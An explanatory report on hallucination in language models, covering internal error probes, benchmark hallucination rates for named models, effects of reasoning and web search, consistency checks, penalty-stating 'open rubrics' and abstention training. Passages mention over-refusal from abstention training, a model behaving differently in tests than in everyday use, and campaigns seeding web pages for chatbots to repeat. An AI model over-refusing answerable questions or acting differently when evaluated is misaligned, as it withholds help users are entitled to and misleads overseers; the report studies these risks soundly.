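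A small classifier that reads the circuit's activity made the correct decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models themselves. It also improved results on two new question sets by an average of 6.9 points. A similar classifier that reads the same number of components outside the circuit produced almost no improvement. However, an older detector that reads whole hidden states reached about 79%, so developers can get much of the practical benefit without identifying the circuit.

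The study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, which include most of the invented birthdays and titles discussed so far. It also does not establish why models develop such a strong push towards answering, though training that rewards guesses is an obvious possible cause.

### Does a model know that it does not know?

A model's hidden states carry information about what it can answer, and that information affects its behaviour. The model may still be unable to report its ignorance. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "Yes" even for names it did not know.

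The signal also doesn't reliably indicate whether an answer is true. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often appear together. For an obscure person, it has no such association and picks any plausible city. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separated these two kinds of error in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B by blocking attention to the person's name and measuring how far the model's prediction shifted. A large shift meant the error came from an association with the name.

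Existing detectors distinguished Llama's unconnected guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but managed only 0.48 to 0.69 for false associations, which is close to chance at the lower end. Training the model to refuse worked on 82% of the unconnected guesses but only 33% of the false associations. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether the model is recalling information, whether or not the information is true. False associations made up 16% of Llama's errors, but nearly 30% for the most popular subjects, which are probably the ones users ask about most.

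If a model's hidden states held private information about its errors, they should predict those errors better than another model's hidden states do. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found little or no advantage on ordinary test sets. One reason is that any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. On questions where only one was right, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics.

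Much of what probes detect is therefore how hard a question is, which another model can also detect. But difficulty does not explain everything they detect. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) finds that hidden states early in the reasoning add little information beyond difficulty when comparing different questions, but still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

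### How well internal signals predict errors

Even simple signals can help predict errors. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier Gemma 2B chat model that is active on ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. Its activity just before the model answered predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73.

Predictions often get worse on new topics. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that error detectors carry over only between tasks that need similar skills. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, suspected that probes relied on shortcuts such as answer length. They added the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained a probe to predict whether the word was accurate. Right and wrong answers appeared equally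 often with each word, so the probe could not predict this from answer length alone.

The probes were trained on TriviaQA questions, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Their AUROC was 0.69–0.76 on new TriviaQA questions, 0.68–0.74 on a second question set, and 0.57–0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. For Gemma 2 2B, a conventional probe fell from 0.77 on TriviaQA to 0.54 on PopQA, while the new one fell from 0.76 to 0.65. This is an improvement, but an AUROC of 0.7 still means that a wrong answer outscores a right one in three comparisons out of ten. Such a probe could help someone choose which answers to check first, but it could not certify an answer as correct.

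It is uncertain how far these results apply to frontier models. Most studies use smaller open models, because researchers need access to hidden states, and most ask short factual questions. Servedio (2025) warns that many earlier findings came from artificial true and false statements, which may not represent text that models write. Long reasoning adds another difficulty. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), when OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B used its high reasoning setting, a simple probe predicted its success with an AUROC of only 0.64, although a more complex probe reached 0.76.

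### Facts that are stored but not retrieved

Even a perfect error detector would only show that an answer should be withheld or checked. It would not supply the right answer, but sometimes that answer is stored in the model and the question doesn't elicit it.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested which of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia were stored in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and which the models knew. They examined only the models' outputs. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the original text that led up to it. It counted as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a question in one direction asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and a question in the other asks where Oasis played its first gig.

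The frontier models in the study had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without written-out reasoning they failed to recall 25–33% of them. With reasoning, the models recalled 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly. Rare facts were only slightly less likely to be stored than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 percentage points. These storage figures probably don't apply to knowledge in general, since developers are likely to give Wikipedia priority in training. A birthday that appears once on an obscure page may not be stored.

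Rewording a question can also bring out a correct answer that the model first failed to give. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) found in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that 62% of the wrong answers from two open models were recoverable, meaning that the model gave the right answer under at least one rewording, instruction or sampling setting. For 36%, the model kept giving wrong answers without expressing uncertainty. Telling the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain cut that group to 4%, mostly because they admitted uncertainty where they had been confidently wrong.

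The term "recoverable" is generous, because the model typically answered such a question correctly in only 13–17% of rewordings. A user who does not know the answer cannot easily pick out the right one, and asking repeatedly may not reveal it. Rewording a question has more effect than repeating it. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that, when models always chose the most likely token, repeating a question changed whether the answer was correct in 0.2–4.9% of cases, while rewording it did so in up to 16.4%.

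The preceding conversation can also keep a model from producing a fact it has stored. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) began with facts that a model got right in two different wordings, then pressed it to accept a false answer. In 46 conversations where Llama 3.2 3B gave in, they asked the question again. It answered correctly 16 times with the full conversation in view, and 42 times when they replaced the conversation with the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. They found no statistically reliable effect in the Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested. In a separate test of 47 Llama conversations, changing only the wording of the final question made no reliable difference.

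## How often do frontier models hallucinate, and why do published rates disagree?

Published hallucination rates disagree partly because tests divide the number of wrong answers by different totals. In the SimpleQA results described earlier, GPT-5-mini got 20.8% of the questions wrong and abstained on 63.2%. Its hallucination rate could be reported as 21% of all questions, 25% of the questions it did not get right, or 57% of the questions it answered. Tests also differ in how hard their questions are and in what they count as an error, so published rates for leading models range from about 1% to over 90%.

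### AA-Omniscience

Some of the most current figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision of a specialist knowledge test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then used the results of several companies' models to make sure the final set was hard. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as the type of JavaScript error that results from using the delete operator on "super.prop".

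The models have no search engine or documents. Their instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, which most of the benchmarks in the survey by Kalai and colleagues did not do. Another model then sorts each answer into one of four classes. For a question about the heat content of coal coke, where the right answer is 24.8, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of answers in these four classes, the three main measures are:

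accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Because the denominator excludes correct answers, this rate differs from how often the model's answers are wrong.

For v1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the new version with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which means it answered about 12% of questions wrong. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate works out to about 12/21, or 57%. Because both scores are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

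Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, has a hallucination rate of only 4%. When it doesn't have the right answer, it almost always abstains or gives a partial answer, whereas Fable 5.2 gives a wrong answer in more than half of such cases. But Carbon lacks the right answer more often. The top three net scores all belong to Fable 5.2, at different settings, and the lowest is 64, so Carbon's net score is at most 64. Given its 4% hallucination rate, its accuracy is therefore at most about 65%.

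A low hallucination rate is not impressive by itself. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, but judging by its name, it has only 1.7 billion parameters. A model that small can't store many specialist facts, so it presumably declines most of the questions.

### Choosing between knowledge and caution

Which of the two leading models is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention or partial answer scores 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. Over 100 questions, Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12λ. If Carbon's accuracy is 65%, it answers 4% of the other 35 questions wrongly and scores 65 − 1.4λ. The table also shows Carbon's score if its accuracy were only 50%.

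| Points lost per wrong answer (λ) | Fable 5.2 | Carbon, if 65% accurate | Carbon, if 50% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 65 | 50 |
| 1 | 67 | 64 | 48 |
| 3 | 43 | 61 | 44 |
| 10 | −41 | 51 | 30 |

At 65% accuracy, Carbon overtakes Fable 5.2 once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 1.3 times the credit for a right one. At 50% accuracy, the threshold is about 2.9 times. Fable 5.2 is therefore the better choice for someone collecting leads to look up later, since a wrong lead wastes only a little time, while Carbon is better for someone who will act on a drug dose without checking it. The official net score sets this ratio, λ, at 1, which is too low for many professional uses.

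Readers mostly want to know how likely an answer is to be wrong. If partial answers are rare, about 13% of Fable 5.2's answers on this test are wrong. Carbon's share would be about 2% at 65% accuracy and 4% at 50%. The questions were chosen to be hard, so the error rate on everyday questions is probably much lower.

The test also uses only English questions, many from American and British sources, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that having GPT-5 write them could favour related models. Memorized questions don't seem to be a serious problem yet. The company has published a tenth of the original questions, but when it launched v1.1, the 86 models it tested had average scores on the public and private questions within 0.2 points of each other, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991.

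### Claims that have to match a source

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots in a way many people use them, for long answers over several turns, often with web search. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. After the first answer, another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Each question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

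A judging system splits the answers into individual claims, finds the cited sources, and reads their full text if necessary, including PDFs. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. For example, one model cited the SimpleQA paper for a statement that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists but doesn't support the claim, because SimpleQA questions must have answers that don't change over time.

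The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of checkable claims. An abstention contains no checkable claims, so it doesn't affect the rate. For programming, the judge instead marks a whole response as hallucinated if it contains an invented package, import or function.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search reduced the rate from 53.8% to 38.2%. However, search made Opus 4.5 slightly worse on programming (29.0%, against 25.7% without it) and GPT-5.2 slightly worse on legal cases.

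Search eliminated a larger proportion of non-existent sources than of unsupported claims. On the research questions, the share of claims from Opus 4.5 with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose content the source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, bad references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Unsupported claims are also harder for readers to catch, because they have to read the source, whereas they can often spot a missing source by following the link.

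A hallucination rate of 60% includes true statements with the wrong citation, so the share of false statements may be lower. Citing detailed sources from memory is also an unusually hard task. The judge makes mistakes too. On a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators about the content 87.9% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

In conversations on the three subjects that require citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, probably because models build on their own earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. In programming conversations, the rate tended to fall, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower.

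### Questions about things that do not exist

Researchers can test whether a model recognizes the limits of its knowledge by asking about something they made up. Any information the model gives about it must be invented. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, created 62,411 such concepts by recombining parts of real ones. Their program turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" and combined parts of real event names into "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any result that appeared in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens of text. Their hallucination rate is the share of all questions on which the model does not abstain.

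The wording of the question makes a large difference. Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the two newest models tested, wrongly accepted an invented term in only 6% of cases when asked whether it existed, but gave an answer in 42% when asked what it meant. The rates for the slightly older Gemini 3.5 Flash were 7% and 37%, so the newer model was not better overall. A question about meaning implies that the term exists, and the models often answer as if it does. When asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" took place, the small open model Gemma 3 12B answered North Tarrytown, New York.

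Across the full set, average hallucination rates for six small open models ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Llama's low rate may partly reflect general caution, because it also declined relatively many questions about common, real concepts. The benchmark counts abstentions as successes, but Jung and Gonen found false information about related topics in 11 of the 64 abstaining responses they inspected.

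Invented concepts are useful mainly as a substitute for rare ones, whose facts are harder to check in large numbers. Across models and question types, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those on rare concepts, compared with 0.31 for common ones. But in a separate test of short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much more often on made-up artworks and papers than on obscure real ones. The two results are compatible because models that abstain more on invented concepts can also abstain more on rare ones, even if the two rates differ. Fan and colleagues suggest that models have seen traces of obscure real papers and that this is enough to encourage a guess. Tests on invented concepts may therefore overestimate how often models abstain on obscure real ones.

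### Inventing what a document does not contain

All these tests measure what a model knows or can find, which is a different ability from staying faithful to a supplied document. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani) tests one part of faithfulness with 204 questions about metrics that the supplied documents do not contain. The inputs are very long, and a model fails if it fabricates evidence for the metric. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 100% when working as an agent. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. A summary can also include fabricated evidence, but it can distort or omit what the document does contain too, and this test doesn't measure those errors.

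The ranking on knowledge questions is quite different. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) lists hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 36% for Opus 4.8 on the original AA-Omniscience as of June. GPT-5.5 guessed far more often than Opus 4.8 when it lacked a fact, but was far less likely to invent evidence that was missing from a document. A company that relied on the knowledge test to choose a model for processing contracts would choose badly.

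Some tests of professional work now check for hallucinations. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, graders compare each finished document with its source files. A document that contains a material hallucination receives no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

### One model, several rates

A single test can also produce more than one rate. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asks models for an overview of about 200 words on a random subject from Wikidata, a large public database of facts. The overview must include three particular details, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children. The first rate is the share of responses, excluding abstentions, that do not match a description of the subject. The second is the number of incorrect details divided by the maximum possible score. It counts a missing detail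 as incorrect, even though the model has invented nothing.

The first rate falls from 55% for small open models to 12% for large commercial ones, while the second falls only from just over 50% to just under 30%. Large models usually identify the subject correctly but still get details wrong or leave them out. Abstention had its usual effect of lowering the error rate. GPT-5-mini had the lowest first rate, 7.7%, but declined to answer half of the questions. The results cover only models from 2025 and earlier.

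GPT-5 appears in several of these studies, so comparing its results shows how much they depend on the test. Fan and colleagues also mention the GPT-5 family's result on LongFact, an older test that asks for long answers on well-documented topics.

| Test | What the rate measures | Rate for GPT-5 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, original version | Wrong answers, out of all answers that were not correct | 81% (high reasoning) | Jackson and colleagues |
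| HalluHard, no search | Claims without support from the cited source, out of all checkable claims; whole responses for programming | 72%, or 65% with reasoning | Fan and colleagues |
| KGHaluBench, details | Wrong or missing details, out of the maximum score | 24% | Robertson and colleagues |
| KGHaluBench, subject | Responses that do not match the subject, out of all that were not abstentions | 8% | Robertson and colleagues |
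| LongFact, no search | Errors in long answers on well-documented topics | About 1% (best in the GPT-5 family) | Fan and colleagues |

The choice of test can reverse a comparison between models. On the original AA-Omniscience, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 26%, far below GPT-5's 81%. On HalluHard, its rate was 79.5%, higher than GPT-5's. Haiku 4.5 was good at declining short questions, but it knew much less, with an accuracy of 16% against GPT-5's 39%. Its lack of knowledge probably mattered more when a task called for a detailed answer with citations.

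None of these tests uses a representative sample of what people ask chatbots, so none measures how often everyday answers contain hallucinations. They are more useful for comparing models on a task similar to the one a user has in mind.

Web search can also make a test obsolete. SimpleQA was difficult for models without tools, but Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1%. About 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are probably wrong, so there is little room for improvement.

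### Does reasoning reduce hallucination?

Written-out reasoning could reduce or increase hallucination. It helps models recall facts they have stored, as *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* showed, and gives them a chance to detect their own uncertainty. But it can also lead to longer answers with more claims. Reasoning alone doesn't determine how often a model errs. Both o4-mini and GPT-5-mini are reasoning models, yet o4-mini made almost four times as many errors on SimpleQA.

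A fairer comparison changes the reasoning setting of a single model. On the legal questions in HalluHard, Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Most of the benefit came from having some reasoning at all. For Claude Opus 4.5, the low, medium and high settings made almost no difference (46.2%, 44.7% and 44.8%), although the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. If the rate stays the same while the answers contain more claims, the user gets more false or unsupported claims in total. DeepSeek's reasoning model (76.8%) did no better than its ordinary one (75.8%).

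The benefit was small in *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that compares models' answers with a reference world. On the benchmark's hardest grid-world tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a hallucination rate of 19.5% in the ordinary version and 17.8% in the version marked "T", presumably for "thinking". Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rates of 20.0% and 17.9%. OpenAI's older o3 had the lowest rate, 15.5%, compared with 17.1% for GPT-5.5.

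In tests with invented concepts, Jung and Gonen found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in most of the others. These were different models, however, so something other than reasoning could explain the gap. When they changed only the reasoning setting, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B did better with more reasoning, giving a meaning for 55% of invented terms at the low setting and 41% at medium. This comparison is also imperfect, because they left out cases where the model ran out of space before answering at the medium setting.

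On AA-Omniscience v1.1, more reasoning seems to improve Fable 5.2's accuracy but not its tendency to guess. Accuracy rises from 77% at the third-highest reasoning setting to 79% at the highest, while the hallucination rate, calculated from the rounded scores, is about 57% at both.

Whether a model uses its reasoning to recognize when it doesn't know an answer probably depends on how its developer trained it. In the short-question test by Fan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure subjects, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less with reasoning.

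### Are the newest models better?

Invented references, once the best-known kind of hallucination, have become rare in the newest models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) took 50 widely cited findings and repeated tests behind them on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. In one of the original studies, Walters and Wilder (2023) asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works GPT-3.5 cited did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented citations, though some other models still invented them. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the results as showing that the rate for frontier models is zero or close to it.

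The near-zero rate is compatible with HalluHard's results, in which 38.6% of Opus 4.5's claims on research questions had bad references. Opus 4.5 is an older model, and half of those questions came from papers with no more than 30 citations. A review of a well-known field is an easier task, so the near-zero rate may not hold for obscure literature.

Queen and Zou classify a finding as "expired" if a trend line across the models shows that no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by September 2026. They found that 44% of the findings had expired, including fabricated citations and miscounted letters. Another 34% had weakened, including hallucinations in niche fields and invented names of software packages. The remaining 22% had persisted or grown stronger. Errors about well-documented matters have thus declined faster than errors about obscure ones, as one would expect if models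 now store more facts but still produce guesses about those they lack.

The tendency to guess did not decline steadily, at least until mid-2026. On the original AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate of Anthropic's Opus models fell from 48% for Opus 4.1 to 36% for Opus 4.8. The rate for OpenAI's flagship rose from 81% for GPT-5 to 86% for GPT-5.5, and arrowtsx.dev gives 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In September, LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported a significant reduction in hallucinations for OpenAI's next flagship but otherwise found no major advance in independent tests. The gap between Carbon and Fable 5.2 on v1.1 shows that frontier developers' models still differ greatly in how often they guess.

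## What reduces hallucination, and at what cost?

Anything that makes a model decline more questions will lower its hallucination rate, so the useful measure of a remedy is how many right answers it loses for each wrong one it prevents. Web search instead supplies facts the model lacks, but it also introduces new errors.

### Asking twice and comparing the answers

A model with no information about someone's birthday will usually give a different date each time it is asked. A consistency check uses this by sampling two or more answers to the same question and abstaining if they disagree. If the guesses are spread evenly over 365 dates, two attempts will agree only once in 365 times. The check works much less well when a model strongly favours one wrong answer. If it gives a wrong city a probability of 80%, two attempts will agree on that city 64% of the time. This is probably often the case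 with the false associations that Cheang and colleagues studied, such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple version on four frontier models, using all the SimpleQA questions. Each model answered every question twice, then received the question with both answers and judged whether they were consistent. The program returned the first answer if the model judged them consistent and "I don't know" otherwise. The table shows the results with and without the check. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from rounded scores, so they could be off by a point or two.

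| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

With the check, Gemini 3 Pro's share of right answers fell by 10 points and its share of wrong answers by 19. For GPT-5, the drops were 7 and 30 points. The check is worth using if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one for Gemini, or about a quarter for GPT-5. On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, however, all four models score lower with the check.

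Even with the check, about 13% of the answers Gemini 3 Pro still gave were wrong, as were 25% of GPT-5's and 37% of Opus 4.5's. Opus 4.5 improved least, perhaps because it was already declining a third of the questions, including many on which its answers would have varied. The check also takes three model calls instead of one, which adds a lot of computation when each call involves long reasoning.

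More elaborate versions sample more answers. One well-known method, semantic entropy, sorts the samples into groups with the same meaning and measures how widely they are spread:

H = −Σ p(g) × log p(g)

Here p(g) is the share of the samples in group g. Ten answers that all have the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten that all differ in meaning give 2.3. Grouping by meaning keeps "Paris" and "the French capital" from counting as a disagreement. But Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that no method based on agreement catches an error the model makes consistently.

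### Stating the penalty in the question

Whether a model should guess depends on how bad a wrong answer would be, and ordinary questions don't include that information. Kalai and colleagues compare a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. They propose the "open rubric", a test question that includes its own scoring rule.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

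p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With L = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with L = 9 it is 90%. The instructions can instead give partial credit for abstaining, which leads to the same decisions. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns nothing, the threshold is again 75%. The experiment used this second form because its incentive is easier to understand.

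The next table gives the average score per question when a wrong answer loses one point. It shows the separate and combined effects of stating the rule and using the consistency check.

| Model | Plain question | Rule stated | Consistency check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

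Stating the rule takes only a sentence or two and costs almost nothing. For Grok 4 and Opus 4.5, it helped about as much as the consistency check. Adding the check improved all four models' scores further, and did so at penalties of 3 and 9 as well.

At those higher penalties, though, all four models scored below zero without the check. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. To score above zero with a penalty of 3, a model must be right on more than three quarters of the questions it answers. The models generally abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough to keep their scores above zero.

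The check also helped when wrong answers carried no penalty, but it took a different form. Abstaining is pointless without a penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead, and accuracy rose by one or two points rather than falling as it had earlier. This is central to the case for open rubrics. A developer can adopt the check and still do well on a test of plain accuracy, because the instructions specify when the system should guess.

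A penalty alone would partly achieve this. The check raised scores at a penalty of 1 even when the question didn't mention the penalty. Open rubrics also remove the need to agree on one correct penalty for all uses, because testers can try several and measure whether the model adjusts.

Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary questions are more realistic, because users rarely say how confident an answer should be. A model could learn to follow the rule in tests but keep guessing in everyday conversation. Their experiment can't rule this out, because it changed the instructions given to finished models and didn't train any on open rubrics. The scoring also doesn't allow for a hedged reply such as "I would guess 1912", which is often what a person would want.

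The caveat matters less for someone who uses a model through a company's own software, because the company can state in the standing instructions how serious an error would be and can add a consistency check.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also build the penalty into training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. TruthRL, a method from 2025, gives different rewards for right answers, abstentions and errors.

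GPT-5-mini, also from 2025, shows how well a trained model can choose which questions to answer. When Kalai and colleagues told it always to make its best guess on SimpleQA, the share of questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its share of right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. It was therefore right on about 9% of the questions it would otherwise have declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. Abstaining had prevented roughly ten wrong answers for every right one it lost. GPT-5-mini was also slightly more accurate than o4-mini (21.8% against 20.2%) when both were told to guess, so its low accuracy without that instruction was a result of abstaining.

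It is less clear how to produce this behaviour reliably. Terven and colleagues compared two approaches on short factual questions, using the open model Qwen3-14B. The first trained the model itself by reinforcement learning, with the required confidence threshold stated in each question. They ran it twelve times, varying how they grouped the sampled answers, whether each question appeared with one threshold or several, and whether the reward followed the stated threshold. None of these changes produced a consistent gain.

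The second approach left the answering model unchanged and trained a copy of it to judge whether a proposed answer was right. The training data came from 2,000 TriviaQA questions, with four sampled answers each. A system then showed an answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold. This approach was compared with a filter that took less compute, which asked the original model whether the answer was true and adjusted the resulting probability to match its actual success rate.

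On new TriviaQA questions, the trained selector let through answers to 30.9% of the questions, compared with 20.2% for the filter that needs less compute, and the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. That is about 264 right answers per 1,000 questions instead of 156, with about 45 wrong ones in both cases. This is a rare improvement that did not require giving up right answers.

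The gain did not carry over fully to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. The selector still beat the filter that needs less computation, but it scored worse than always abstaining because too many of its released answers were wrong to meet the tests' thresholds of 65% and 85%. Probes that read a model's hidden states also work less well on new topics.

The reinforcement-learning result is weak evidence of what a frontier developer could achieve, because each run used 504 questions on a single small machine. Another possible obstacle is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already tries. If the model almost never says "I don't know", there is little abstaining to reward, so developers often start by training it on worked examples of abstaining.

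The main risk of all such training is over-refusal, where a model declines questions it could have answered. Developers can easily cause this by accident, because making a model more cautious overall reduces errors even if it gets no better at recognizing which answers are doubtful. Nguyen and colleagues saw this when they amplified the components that promote abstention. Developers who report a lower hallucination rate should therefore also report the share of questions the model answered and the accuracy of those answers.

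A model could instead answer and state its confidence, leaving the user to decide whether to rely on the answer. Studies reviewed by Terven and colleagues found that training can teach models to state useful probabilities, but that models often overstate their confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, most models had a calibration error above 70% when Kalai and colleagues checked the leaderboard. Even accurate confidence labels would not be enough, because some users ignore low-confidence warnings.

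### Where search and documents fail

Grounding means basing an answer on documents or search results supplied to the model. It has greatly reduced errors on short factual questions. In HalluHard, it removed most invented sources but left many claims that the cited source did not support.

A grounded answer depends on four steps. A search program has to retrieve a page with the answer. The model then has to select that page over worse ones, read it correctly, and cite it for the right claim. If each step worked 95% of the time and failures were independent, only 81% of answers would get through all four.

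Retrieval can fail because the right page is missing from the results or ranks below an outdated one. People can also manipulate it. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the US broadcaster NPR, describes campaigns and influence operations that write pages hoping chatbots will repeat them. Retrieval also returns some pages written by language models, so an answer can be faithful to its source and still repeat a hallucination.

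*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) mentions a well-known failure of source selection, in which Google's AI search advised people to eat rocks and glue cheese onto pizza. The model did not have to invent anything, because the advice came from jokes on the web that it treated as serious.

The wording of a question also affects which sources a chatbot uses. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good describes how seven chatbots and AI search tools answered questions about US elections. When a question repeated an attack on a candidate, reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%. Local news rose to 31%, and the shares for partisan outlets, social media and fact-checkers also rose.

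Errors in reading and citation are harder to notice because the answer comes with a real link. Columbia University's Tow Center tested ChatGPT Search soon after its launch by asking it where quotations came from. According to *The Rise of AI Search*, it was confidently wrong in 146 of 200 attempts. In a 2025 follow-up, AI search engines cited the wrong news source 60% of the time. Those systems are now old, and identifying a quotation is harder than answering most questions, but the errors matter because a citation is meant to let readers check the claim. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

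### AI assistants on the news

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025), an association of public broadcasters, released the largest study of grounded answers about news, which it ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They graded the responses for accuracy, sourcing, context and separation of opinion from fact.

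At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of the responses. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with the study defines this as a problem that could materially mislead the user. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, were the most common and affected 31% of responses. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. When minor problems are included, 81% of responses had some issue, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*.

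The 20% is closer to a factual error rate than the 45%, which is sometimes quoted as one, though even the 20% includes information that was once true. Gemini also had a large effect on the average. It had a significant sourcing issue in 72% of its responses, while the full report by the EBU and BBC puts each of the other three assistants below 25%. If each assistant supplied an equal share of the responses, Gemini produced more than half of the significant sourcing issues. That suggests a fault in how Gemini handled citations at the time, one its developer could fix without a better model.

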